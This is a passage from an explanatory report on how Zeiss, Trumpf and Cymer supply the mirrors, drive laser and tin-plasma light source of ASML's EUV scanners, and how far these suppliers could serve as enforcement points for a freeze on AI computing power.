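# Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer: the suppliers behind ASML's EUV machines as an enforcement point for an AI compute freeze

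## What do Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer do, and why look past ASML?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company in the world that makes EUV machines, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It designs and assembles the machines but buys most of the parts. Two German firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the laser respectively. Cymer, a San Diego firm that ASML bought in 2013, develops and builds the light source. The most advanced AI chips depend on EUV, so governments that wanted to stop the growth of AI computing power could try controlling the supply of these machines or of the parts that go into them.

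### How a scanner prints a chip

Chipmakers build circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is later cut into chips. For each layer, the factory deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto the coating, and bakes and develops it. Reactive gases then etch away the material that the resist doesn't cover. The factory may also fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties, then it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. ASML says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

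Lithography is the projection step, done by a machine called a scanner. ZEISS's *EUV lithography* compares the process to a slide projector. A first set of optics, the illuminator, shapes the beam from the light source and directs it at the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The projection optics then shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer. After each exposure the scanner moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 220 wafers an hour.

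### Wavelength and the resolution formula

Light spreads out when it passes through or bounces off a fine pattern. The finer the pattern, the wider the angle of the spread, and any light that leaves at too wide an angle misses the optics and takes the detail with it. Light of a shorter wavelength spreads less. Optics that accept a wider range of angles catch more of what does spread. Engineers put both facts into one formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

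smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles the optics accept. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone of light that converges on the wafer and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap above the wafer. In vacuum n is 1, and in air it is very nearly 1, so NA can't exceed 1 there. Immersion lithography raises this limit by putting a thin layer of water, which has a higher index, between the lens and the wafer.

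The last term, k1, covers everything else about the process, including how the beam strikes the mask, how the mask is drawn and how the resist behaves. ASML gives the physical lower limit of k1 as 0.25. This limit exists because the optics need at least two beams of diffracted light to form an image of parallel lines, and the lines are finest when the two beams arrive from opposite edges of the cone. The pattern then repeats every wavelength / (2 × NA). Each line is half of one repeat, so its width is 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

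With the NA values in ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* and a realistic k1 of 0.32, a standard EUV scanner comes out at 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. The same sum for the other main types gives:

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.32 | At the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 46 nm | 36 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 10 nm |
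| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 6 nm |

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) is the older method. Its optics accept a far wider cone of light than those of any EUV scanner, but it prints coarser features because its wavelength is 14 times longer and its aperture only four times larger. In practice, chipmakers print features finer than 46 nm with immersion DUV. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nm as the finest feature that 193 nm light has printed, which implies a k1 of about 0.27 and leaves almost no room for improvement in a single exposure.

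The step to EUV was also much larger than the steps before it. ASML's first scanners used light of 436 nm, and later ones used 365, 248 and 193 nm, with each change shortening the wavelength by about a third at most. The change to EUV, from 193 to 13.5 nm, shortened it by 93%. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused by mirrors instead of lenses. An EUV source makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser, because the lamps and gas lasers in older scanners can't produce it. Each of these problems became the speciality of one supplier.

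### Why leading AI chips use EUV

A chipmaker that has only immersion DUV can still print below 38 nm by using multi-patterning. It splits the pattern of one layer across several masks and exposes the wafer several times, so that each set of lines falls between the lines of the last. This takes more masks and process steps, and every extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment. EUV prints the same layer in one exposure, or at least in fewer.

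So, down to some feature size, chipmakers can do without EUV if they accept higher costs and lower yields. Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is widely reported to have used DUV equipment to produce the 7 nm chips in Huawei's phones. Labels such as "7 nm" and "2 nm" name generations of chip technology and don't measure anything on the chip. ASML sells its standard EUV scanner, which has a resolution of 13 nm, for making "2 nm" chips. Even with EUV, the finest layers can need two or three exposures, which again raises costs and lowers yields. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5000* presents the first high-NA model as the way to return to one exposure, with features 1.7 times smaller and transistors packed 2.9 times more densely. ASML expects the high-NA line to start supporting volume production in 2027.

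An AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs large models, combines a processor with stacks of fast memory. ASML says that makers of the most complex chips need its latest EUV systems. Memory makers' dependence on EUV is newer. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, calls EUV essential for them too and says they use it for more and more of their layers. Even on these chips, DUV scanners print most layers, and EUV prints only the most demanding ones. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, and *ASML* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) counts 48 EUV machines among the year's deliveries. According to heise online, a standard EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million and a high-NA one about €350 million.

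Sales of EUV machines are an obvious place to start limiting AI computing power, because one company sells them all, about 48 a year, and each is very expensive. But the DUV route would stay open, and the scanners already in factories (the installed base) would keep printing chips even if new sales stopped.

### ASML and its three sub-suppliers

ASML buys about 80% of the materials in its products, by value on its bill of materials, from roughly 900 product-related suppliers. The most important suppliers for EUV are Zeiss, Trumpf and, if it still counts as a supplier, Cymer.

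| Firm | Place | Part | Country of jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Veldhoven | Complete scanner | Netherlands |
| Zeiss (its chip-optics company, Carl Zeiss SMT) | Oberkochen | Illuminator, projection mirrors, collector | Germany |
| Trumpf | Ditzingen | Drive laser | Germany |
| Cymer (now ASML San Diego) | San Diego, California | Light source | United States |

The last column shows only where each firm is based. Cymer has a Dutch owner, and the US claims legal authority over some goods made abroad.

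Zeiss is the clearest case of dependence. ASML names it as the sole supplier of its optics, under an exclusive arrangement, and states that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not make optics for a prolonged period. The risk sections of annual reports tend to be pessimistic because companies write them to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, but ASML describes few of its other supply risks in such absolute terms.

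Trumpf makes the drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser that turns the tin into light-emitting plasma. ZEISS wrote that no economical alternative to this laser exists, though it is Trumpf's partner in developing EUV and so not a neutral judge. The claim leaves open the possibility of an uneconomical alternative, which would matter to a state willing to pay any price. TRUMPF (2025) describes the company's partnership with ASML as exclusive. Trumpf's newest EUV laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons.

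Cymer differs from the other two suppliers because ASML owns it. ASML bought the firm to speed up EUV development, and the San Diego site now takes light sources from research to the factory floor, according to ASML's *San Diego at a glance*.

Zeiss has supplied the optics for every ASML system since the late 1980s, including DUV scanners, and Cymer in San Diego also makes DUV light sources. A rule enforced at either firm could therefore reach part of the multi-patterning route. Trumpf's drive laser has no role in a DUV scanner, which takes its light from an argon fluoride laser or an older type of source. Enforcement at these three firms would not give complete control of DUV, because Nikon of Japan also makes immersion scanners. Lin puts Nikon's share of the immersion scanner market at 9%, based on data from around 2021.

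### A freeze and an export denial

Existing controls on these machines are export denials, which stop the seller from supplying particular countries or firms but let it supply everyone else. Lin notes that the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of EUV scanners and some immersion DUV scanners, and that ASML needs a licence to export any EUV system. A compute freeze, whether agreed or imposed, would instead stop growth in AI computing power for every buyer, including those in the countries that enforce it.

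Export controls on China have so far had little visible effect on ASML's accounts. Customers in China still provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, and total sales rose by 15.6%. Under a freeze, ASML would lose sales from customers the controls don't target. Buyers in Taiwan and South Korea accounted for just over half of its sales in 2025.

The two policies also need different information. Enforcing a denial requires knowing where a machine is going, while enforcing a freeze requires knowing how many machines exist worldwide and whether the total is rising. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a distinction by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state with authority over a central node in a network can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what flows through the node (the panopticon effect). Denial relies mostly on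 the chokepoint effect, while a freeze needs both.

Evidence about export controls is therefore only a partial guide to how a freeze would work. Export controls still allow the firms with the most experience of running EUV scanners, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, to have them, and those firms have no reason to help anyone copy the machines. A freeze would restrict those firms too.

### Are deeper layers more durable?

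The argument for looking past ASML is that layers further back in the supply chain are harder to replicate, so a rule enforced there will last longer. An enforcement point is a place where someone can uphold a rule by withholding or counting goods, and its durability is how long it keeps working.

Akimitsu's measurements lend the claim some support, because they show concentration broadly rising towards the physical inputs. The paper scores each layer of the AI industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, the fast memory in AI accelerators 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000.

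But the index can go no higher than 10,000, and ASML is already there. Zeiss, as the only supplier of ASML's EUV optics, would get the same score, so the index can't show which of the two is the better place to enforce a rule. Concentration is also a poor measure of how hard something is to produce elsewhere. Production of gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800 and comes earlier in the supply chain than lithography, yet Akimitsu finds that it is concentrated because of where firms have built processing plants, which industrial policy can change. Lin makes a similar point about the furnaces that grow silicon crystals: few countries make them, but they are simple enough that others might start. A supplier's position further back in the chain is therefore weak evidence that it is a good enforcement point. Any advantage Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer have must come from the parts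 themselves and from who controls them.

Three separate things could end a freeze at any of these firms, and each makes a test of durability.

Resistance to copying depends on how many years and how much money someone outside the rule would need to make a working substitute. The substitute only has to be good enough to make AI chips in useful numbers. Secrecy offers limited protection, since ASML reports that outsiders and its own employees have stolen its intellectual property, and it warns that its suppliers face similar risks.

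Resistance to diversion is how hard it is to move genuine goods into forbidden uses through resale, false paperwork, theft or the misuse of spares. Scanners are fairly easy to track because each is about the size of a bus and few exist. Parts are harder to track because they are smaller and factories legitimately need replacements as long as their existing scanners run. Inspectors would have to distinguish spares from parts meant for a new machine.

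A freeze's political staying power depends on whether the governments and firms that could lift it keep choosing not to. The sub-suppliers bring Germany and the United States into a decision that would otherwise look mainly Dutch, so more governments would have to agree before a freeze began. Once it had begun, a single government that still supported it could keep new EUV scanners from being finished, provided it could withhold its part on its own, because a scanner cannot print without its mirrors or its drive laser.

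## How do Cymer and Trumpf make the light?

The laser in an EUV light source hits about 50,000 tin droplets a second and turns each one into a light-emitting plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. Researchers were publishing results with laser-made plasmas by the early 1990s, but a chip factory needs hundreds of watts of EUV light, steady to within half a percent for months, from a machine whose most delicate mirror is exposed to flying tin. Trumpf says it began developing the laser in 2005, and ASML started shipping 250-watt sources, the first strong enough for mass production, at the end of 2017.

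### Who supplies which part

The drive laser stands in the sub-fab, the equipment floor below the clean room. According to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026), its beam travels through up to 30 metres of pipe and comes up through the factory floor into a vacuum vessel next to the scanner. There it passes through a hole in the middle of the collector and hits the tin.

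The collector's surface is part of an ellipsoid, a shape with two focal points, so it reflects light from one focal point to the other. The plasma forms at the focal point nearer the mirror. The other, called the intermediate focus, lies at a small opening into the scanner. The quoted power of an EUV source is the power at this opening.

| Part | Job | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Fires the tin droplets | ASML San Diego (Cymer) |
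| Vessel, sensors and controls | Hold the vacuum and hydrogen, and time the laser to the droplets | ASML San Diego (Cymer) |
| Drive laser | Makes the pulses that shape and heat the tin | Trumpf |
| Collector | Gathers the EUV light and sends it to the scanner | Zeiss |

TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* divides the work in the same way, and adds that Trumpf also makes components that steer the beam to the tin. At first, ASML connected laser modules that Trumpf supplied. According to Frontier | Winston, ASML later handed over the architecture and system engineering to Trumpf, which now designs the complete laser.

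### The droplets

Inside the droplet generator, a heater melts the tin and an inert gas pushes it through a filter and out of a fine nozzle. A vibrating element breaks up the jet in a regular pattern. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017), a review by Cymer engineers, describes an example in which the jet first breaks into about 5 million droplets a second. Groups of roughly 100 then merge in flight, leaving 50,000 larger droplets a second, 1.5 mm apart. Each merged droplet is 20 to 30 micrometres across, less than half the width of a typical human hair, and must arrive within about 2 micrometres of its intended position.

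The gap between droplets matters because each plasma explosion throws out tin and radiation that can deform the next droplet. The gap equals the droplets' speed divided by their rate, so at 80 metres a second and 50,000 droplets a second it is 1.6 mm. Doubling the rate at the same speed would halve the gap, and more power also makes each explosion more violent. Cymer therefore had to make the droplets travel faster, which takes higher gas pressure. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (high-volume manufacturing; Fomenkov, 2019) gives a similar gap, 1.5 mm, at 80,000 droplets a second, which implies a speed of 120 metres a second.

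A tin droplet 27 micrometres across weighs about 72 billionths of a gram, so a generator that ran all day at 50,000 droplets a second would use roughly 300 grams of tin. All the tin that the laser vaporises has to be kept off the mirror.

### Two pulses for each droplet

In Fomenkov's 2019 figures, the main laser beam is 400 micrometres wide where it meets the tin, while a droplet is 27 micrometres wide. If the beam were evenly bright, a round droplet would catch less than half a percent of the light.

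The laser fires twice. A weak pre-pulse, about 100 micrometres wide, hits the tin droplet first. It boils off a thin layer on one side, and the recoil squashes the rest into a disc or, with a different pre-pulse, blows it into a fine mist. By the time the main pulse arrives, the tin has spread to about the width of the beam. According to *Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018), the shape of the flattened tin is very sensitive to how precisely the pre-pulse hits the droplet.

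The main pulse heats the spread-out tin until its ions emit light at wavelengths around 13.5 nm. Frontier | Winston puts the temperature at about 220,000 °C, while Fomenkov's slides give 30 to 100 electronvolts, equivalent to roughly 350,000 °C to more than a million. The scanner can use only a narrow range of wavelengths, because its multilayer mirrors reflect a band about 2% wide. Tin is a good fuel because its emission peaks inside that band.

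Conversion efficiency is the share of laser energy that comes out as usable EUV light. Only light within the 2% band counts, and only the half of it that heads towards the collector's side. Cymer's source converted about 1% of the laser energy without a pre-pulse, while test sources reached 6% with a pre-pulse that made a low-density cloud.

Fomenkov and colleagues attribute the gain to the laser pulse reaching far more of the tin in a cloud, so that more ions emit light. On dense tin, the pulse deposits its energy in a thin layer at the surface. The cloud also does less damage to the collector, because its density falls off more gradually and its ions are slower. As the plasma expands, the electrons, being lighter, move ahead of the ions, and the separation creates an electric field that pulls the ions outward. Where the density falls off steeply, this field is strong enough to accelerate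 ions to several thousand electronvolts.

The choice of laser also affects how much EUV light escapes the plasma. Carbon dioxide lasers emit infrared light at 10.6 micrometres, a long wavelength that deposits its energy in less dense plasma than a shorter one would. Denser plasma reabsorbs more of the EUV light. Cymer settled on carbon dioxide lasers and tin in 2006.

### Inside the drive laser

Trumpf already made carbon dioxide lasers for cutting and welding sheet metal, but those lasers emit a continuous beam. A tin source needs short pulses, each timed to hit a droplet. No single laser could supply pulses both well controlled and powerful enough, so Trumpf makes weak pulses and then amplifies them.

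The process starts in the seed module, where two small lasers produce pulses averaging a few watts and a first amplifier raises them to about 100 watts, according to TRUMPF. Sensors in the vessel track the tin droplets and trigger the seed pulses so that the light hits them. An outside firm, Access Laser, supplied the seed lasers as of 2017, according to *EUV laser amplifier system* on the trade site optics.org.

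The pulses then pass through four successive power amplifiers, each containing a mixture of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Radio waves pump energy into the gas, mostly by exciting the nitrogen, which passes its energy on to the carbon dioxide. A passing pulse makes the excited carbon dioxide molecules release that energy as more light of the same kind. Blowers circulate the gas to carry off the heat. The beam enters and leaves through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat well. Frontier | Winston names the American firm II-VI as the maker of the windows.

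The chain amplifies the pulses by a factor of more than 10,000, to an average power of 40 kW. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 0.8 joules a pulse. Each pulse lasts well under a microsecond, so its power reaches several megawatts.

The amplifiers also strengthen light travelling backwards. Some of the beam reflects off the tin plasma and returns through the chain, growing at every stage. It can damage the seed module at the start of the chain, and it uses up energy that the gas had stored for the next pulse. With enough amplification, even a faint reflection can start the whole chain lasing by itself.

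Trumpf dealt with returning light in two ways, described in *Beam Quality of Pulsed High Power CO2-Lasers* (Kaschke, 2018), a set of slides from its laser division. A seed isolation module between the seed module and the power amplifiers protects the seed lasers. According to Frontier | Winston, this module roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot. Trumpf also balances the four amplifiers against one another, which lowers output slightly but greatly reduces reflected power. The laser can't use its maximum power on droplets because the reflections would be too strong.

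Kaschke's slides also show that EUV power rose because the laser packed the same energy into shorter pulses, not because its average power increased. Over the generations that led to 250 W of EUV, the laser's average output fell by 13% while its peak power rose by 82%. At the droplet, average power changed by no more than 2% and peak power more than doubled.

Raising the average power as well was slow work. Pumping 60% more cooling water through an amplifier gained about 1%, adjusting the gas mixture gained another 1% or so, and matching the beam better to each amplifier gained about 2%. Firing 20% more pulses a second raised average power by only 10%, because the gas had less time to recharge between pulses. Adding another power amplifier looked likely to gain about 40%, but in 2018 Trumpf had only simulated it.

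Frontier | Winston's profile describes the finished laser as a 40 kW machine with 450,000 parts that weighs over 10 tonnes and takes about ten weeks to assemble, with one laser for each scanner. Other sources support most of these figures. TRUMPF gives the same power. *EUV complexity*, another optics.org item, reports Trumpf's count of more than 457,000 parts and a weight of around 17 tonnes, so "over 10 tonnes" is true but low. Cymer's drawings of the source show one drive laser feeding one vessel, which is consistent with one laser per scanner. The ten-week figure comes only from the profile. Before shipping, Trumpf takes most of the laser apart again to clean out microscopic particles, according to Kaliudis's *Flashes of light in a vacuum* in the company's magazine.

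### The collector and the tin

The collector is a large, extremely smooth mirror with a multilayer coating. It has the worst position in the machine because it faces the plasma directly. Fast tin ions can permanently damage the coating, and tin vapour and droplet fragments settle on the mirror and block light. Because the collector faces upwards, tin that has built up elsewhere in the vessel can also drip onto it.

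Cymer protects it with hydrogen, at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Collisions with the gas slow the ions before they reach the mirror, and a steady flow away from the mirror carries tin vapour with it. The hydrogen also removes tin that has already landed. Heat and radiation from the plasma split some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, and these react with tin:

Sn + 4 H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that the pumps can remove. But stannane breaks down when it touches surfaces covered in tin, which deposits the tin on them again. The net cleaning rate is the rate at which stannane forms multiplied by the share that doesn't redeposit, so the pumps have to remove the gas from the vessel quickly.

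Hydrogen suits the job because it does all this while letting most EUV light through. Fomenkov and colleagues put the acceptable loss at 20 to 30%. More gas would protect the mirror better but leave less light for the chips. More EUV power also heats the hydrogen and thins it between the plasma and the mirror, where it is needed.

Even with this protection, the collector wears out. Engineers measure the wear as reflectivity lost per billion pulses, and a source firing nonstop at 50,000 pulses a second gets through a billion in 5.6 hours. Fomenkov's 2019 slides compare three scanner models, oldest first:

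| Scanner | EUV power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |

On the oldest model, the collector lost a tenth of its reflectivity in about 93 hours of firing, and replacing it took even longer. At the NXE:3400B's rate of degradation, the same loss takes about 370 hours. The next model, the NXE:3400C, has a modular vessel with a door for replacing the collector, which cut the replacement time to under 8 hours.

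By 2019, collector mirrors in the field were lasting more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing, or somewhat over five weeks at the 60% duty cycle that Cymer treats as typical. The industry's early target for the most critical source components was 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Lifetimes may well have improved since, but on the 2019 figures a working scanner needed several collectors a year. Unlike most of the scanner's optics, the collector therefore has to be replaced regularly as well as supplied with each new machine.

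### From laser watts to EUV watts

ASML has published most of the numbers needed to follow the energy through a 250 W source. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) gives 21.5 kW of main-pulse power on the droplet, 6% conversion efficiency, 41% collector reflectivity and a 10% dose margin. The dose is the EUV energy that each square centimetre of photoresist receives. The margin is power the source holds in reserve to make up for weak pulses, since pulses vary slightly in strength.

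Multiplied together, these figures give 476 W, almost twice the real output. They leave out two losses that Fomenkov and colleagues describe elsewhere. The collector catches only part of the light on its side, about 5 steradians out of the 6.28 in a hemisphere, or 80%. The hydrogen absorbs perhaps a quarter of the light. With both included, the sum comes much closer:

| Step | Share kept | Power left |
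|---|---|---|
| Main pulse on the tin | | 21,500 W |
| Conversion to usable EUV | 6% | 1,290 W |
| Light that reaches the collector | 80% | 1,032 W |
| Reflection by the collector | 41% | 423 W |
| Passage through the hydrogen | 75% | 317 W |
| Dose margin | 90% | 286 W |
| Reported output | | 250 W |

The remaining gap of 13% is unsurprising, because the plasma doesn't shine equally in all directions and parts inside the vessel block some light. By far the largest loss is in the plasma, which turns only 6% of the laser's energy into usable light.

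Trumpf's 40 kW is a rating for the laser. In ASML's budget for the 250 W source, only 21.5 kW, just over half of that, reached the tin, although Frontier | Winston has all 40 kW landing there. Part of the difference arises because reflections limit the amplifiers. Newer sources with more EUV power may deliver more laser power to the droplet.

Making the infrared light also wastes electricity. According to Frontier | Winston, a source uses about a megawatt of electricity, so one that delivers 500 W of EUV light turns about 0.05% of its electricity into light the scanner can use. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) lists conversion efficiency and the laser's electrical efficiency among the most critical factors in the source's overall efficiency, and researchers are still working on both.

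### From EUV watts to wafers

The scanner loses most of the light it receives. Between the intermediate focus and the wafer, the light bounces off about ten mirrors, each of which reflects at most 67% of the light that hits it. Ten such reflections leave 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%, so a 250 W source would deliver 4.6 W to the wafer.

The true figure is lower, and ASML doesn't publish it, but its throughput tests set a minimum. The scanner prints 96 fields of 26 by 33 mm on each test wafer at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, which takes 16.5 joules per wafer. Fomenkov's 2019 slides report 170 wafers an hour with a source of roughly 250 W, or one wafer every 21 seconds. At least 0.8 W must therefore reach the wafer, about 0.3% of the source's output, even if the scanner exposes it for all 21 seconds. An older model in Fomenkov and colleagues' review has a similar ratio, with 550 milliwatts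 at the wafer from a 200 W source.

More power shortens each wafer's exposure but not the time the scanner spends moving, aligning and swapping wafers, so output doesn't depend on power alone. In 2018 the NXE:3400B processed 140 wafers an hour at 246 W. A year later the NXE:3400C reached 170 with not much more power, because its optics passed more light and it handled wafers and masks faster.

The resist matters just as much. Fomenkov lists one for 2019 that needed 37 millijoules per square centimetre, nearly twice the test dose, so a factory using it would have needed almost twice the exposure time. Wafer-per-hour ratings are comparable only at the same dose.

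### How the power rose from 10 W to 1,000 W

Cymer came to Trumpf in 2005 for a pulsed carbon dioxide laser beyond any that existed. Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave the project a 5% chance of commercial success and approved it anyway, according to Frontier | Winston. By 2017 Trumpf had spent about €250 million on EUV. The main steps in EUV power, with dose control unless noted, were these:

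| Date | EUV power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 W | At customers |
| 2013 | 50 W | Development only |
| Mid-2014 | over 40 W, later 80 and 100 W | First NXE:3300 systems |
| Late 2015 to early 2016 | 210 W | One-hour demonstration |
| End of 2017 | 250 W | First shipments |
| 2024 | over 500 W | NXE:3800E |
| February 2026 | 1,000 W | Research demonstration announced |

The first sources had no seed laser. A grating stood at one end of the amplifiers and the tin droplet served as the mirror at the other, so the laser fired by itself whenever a droplet crossed the beam. This design was simple and gave perfect timing, but nobody could control the shape of the pulse, and stray reflections drained the stored energy before it could be used. About 8 kW reached the droplet, the conversion efficiency from laser light to EUV was 0.8%, and the dose margin, the reserve used to keep the exposure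 steady, took up 45% of the power.

Seed pulses gave Cymer control of the laser and raised output to 30 W, but conversion stayed at about 1% because the target was still a round droplet. Adding the pre-pulse raised conversion to 2.5%. The lenses that focused the beam still performed poorly in the heat, and three power amplifiers couldn't supply enough energy, so the next version replaced the lenses with mirrors and added a fourth amplifier. A stronger seed module then produced better-shaped pulses and raised conversion above 5%. The last addition was Trumpf's isolation module. A prototype reached 250 W in May 2017, and the industrial version reached it that December.

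Between the 10 W and 250 W sources, laser power on the droplet rose by a factor of 2.7, the share of power left after the dose margin by 1.6, and conversion efficiency by 7.5. Most of the improvement came from learning how to shape and heat the tin, which took both Cymer's work on targets and Trumpf's control over its laser pulses.

Progress since then has mostly followed the same approach. Hummler, ASML's lead system engineer for these sources, says the NXE:3800E passed 500 W through changes to the droplet generator, laser, collector and plasma controls, which let it process 60 more wafers an hour. An ASML conference abstract, copied on the industry forum SemiWiki, describes a next generation of sources above 600 W that use a new laser arrangement to shape the tin.

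On 23 February 2026, Reuters reported that ASML had run an EUV light source at 1,000 W at its site near San Diego. Michael Purvis, its lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that it ran under the same requirements as a customer's machine. The source fires about 100,000 tin droplets a second and hits each with three laser pulses, two to shape the tin and one to heat it. ASML expects the higher power to raise its scanners' output from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030, and sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 W.

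The 1,000 W source isn't a product yet. An ASML spokesperson told heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one, and that the scanner still has to withstand the extra power and move its masks faster. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML sees no remaining obstacles to industrialising the source, but that current industrial sources reach at most 600 W.

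Better light sources raise the output of EUV scanners without adding to their number. ASML earns billions of euros a year from upgrades to installed machines. It told heise online that it couldn't yet confirm whether the 1,000 W source would be available as an upgrade. If it is, a compute freeze that only counted scanners would not account for a large increase in what they can print.

### Full power for months

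ASML and Cymer have repeatedly reached a given power in the laboratory years before they could sell a source that powerful. A Cymer poster from the EUVL Symposium (2011) reported more than 100 W, but with the source off most of the time. In the same poster, Cymer promised chipmakers 20 W by the end of that year and planned a 50 W upgrade by mid-2012. Customers didn't get even 40 W until about 2014. In 2019 Fomenkov reported 500 W in bursts of 15 milliseconds, with the source firing 3% of the time, and wrote that research results usually became products in about two years. Hummler described a scanner source above 500 W in February 2024, more than four years later.

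Short bursts avoid most of the hard problems of running a production source. In 15 milliseconds the hydrogen barely heats up, lenses and mirrors stay cool, and hardly any tin reaches the collector. A burst also doesn't have to meet a dose target, whereas a production source has to keep its energy error below 0.5% on every field it prints while its laser warms up, its droplets drift and its collector slowly dims.

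The remedies also interfere with one another. Stronger pulses make more EUV light but send more light back into the laser. A higher droplet rate adds power but brings each droplet closer to the previous explosion. Extra hydrogen protects the collector but absorbs EUV light. A group that copied one part well would still have to tune it to work with all the others, and much of that tuning depends on data from long-running machines.

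Early EUV sources were often unavailable. In 2012 Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues at Cymer reported availability, the share of time a source is fit to use, of up to 70%, but at a power too low for manufacturing. By 2018 the 250 W machines had enough power, but their availability was only 40% at the end of March and 70 to 80% by November. One customer site averaged just over 1,000 wafers a day for six weeks on a scanner rated at 125 an hour, about a third of its nonstop output, and ASML presented this as an achievement. By late 2019 source availability had passed 85%, and ASML was aiming for about 95% with the NXE:3400C. Droplet generators were by then running for more than 700 hours on average.

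## Why can only Zeiss make the mirrors?

EUV light reflects off a series of mirrors between the tin plasma and the wafer. Zeiss makes all of them except the mask, which has the same kind of reflective coating. Several laboratories in Europe and the United States have made good EUV mirrors in small numbers, but no other company supplies complete sets for production scanners. The main obstacle is the shape of the glass under the coating, and the machines needed to measure that shape, rather than the coating itself.

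### How a multilayer mirror reflects

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the optics have to be mirrors in a vacuum. Ordinary mirrors reflect too little EUV light to work. A boundary between two materials reflects more light the more their refractive indices differ, and at 13.5 nm nearly every material has an index close to 1. A single boundary between molybdenum (about 0.92) and silicon (about 1.00) reflects less than 0.2% of the light that hits it head-on.

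A multilayer mirror stacks many such boundaries so that their weak reflections add up. Light that reflects off the second pair of layers has crossed the first pair twice, once on the way down and once on the way back. If that detour is exactly one wavelength long, the two reflected waves leave the mirror in step and reinforce each other. Each pair therefore has to be about half a wavelength thick. The exact condition is Bragg's law, which ZEISS (2023) gives as:

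wavelength = 2 × n × d × cos θ

Here d is the thickness of one pair, n is the average refractive index of the two materials, and θ is the angle between the light and a line perpendicular to the mirror. For head-on light and an average index of about 0.97, d is 13.5 / (2 × 0.97), or 6.96 nm. In *Optics and multilayer coatings for EUVL systems*, a 2008 book chapter from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Soufli, Bajt and colleagues describe a design with pairs 7.0 nm thick, each with roughly 2.8 nm of molybdenum and 4.1 nm of silicon.

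When waves combine in step, their amplitudes add, and brightness is the square of amplitude. A boundary that reflects 0.16% of the brightness reflects 4% of the amplitude, so a few dozen reflections in step make a strong beam. The layers absorb some of the light, so the deepest pairs receive very little, and adding more pairs soon stops increasing the reflectivity. The Livermore design has 40 pairs. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* mentions up to 100 layers, or 50 pairs. Both sources put the best reflectivity at about 70%.

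Each mirror needs its own coating because, under Bragg's law, the right layer thickness depends on the angle at which light hits the mirror. In one of the six-mirror designs that Soufli and colleagues analyse, the central ray hits one mirror at 3.2 degrees and another at 14.7 degrees, so the second mirror's layer pairs have to be about 3% thicker. The tolerance on layer thickness is 0.2%, according to slides from Zeiss (Kaiser, 2019). That is 0.014 nm per pair, less than a tenth of the diameter of a silicon atom. If a mirror's layers have the wrong thickness, it reflects a slightly different band of wavelengths, and light outside even one mirror's band never reaches the wafer.

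### How much light reaches the wafer

Small losses compound over a chain of mirrors. At 70% per reflection, 11 reflections pass 0.70¹¹ of the light, or about 2%.

| Reflectivity of each mirror | Light left after 10 reflections | After 11 reflections | Output with 11 mirrors, relative to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 69% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 85% |
| 67% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 62% |
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 44% |
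| 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 18% |

One percentage point of reflectivity is thus worth about 15% of the scanner's light.

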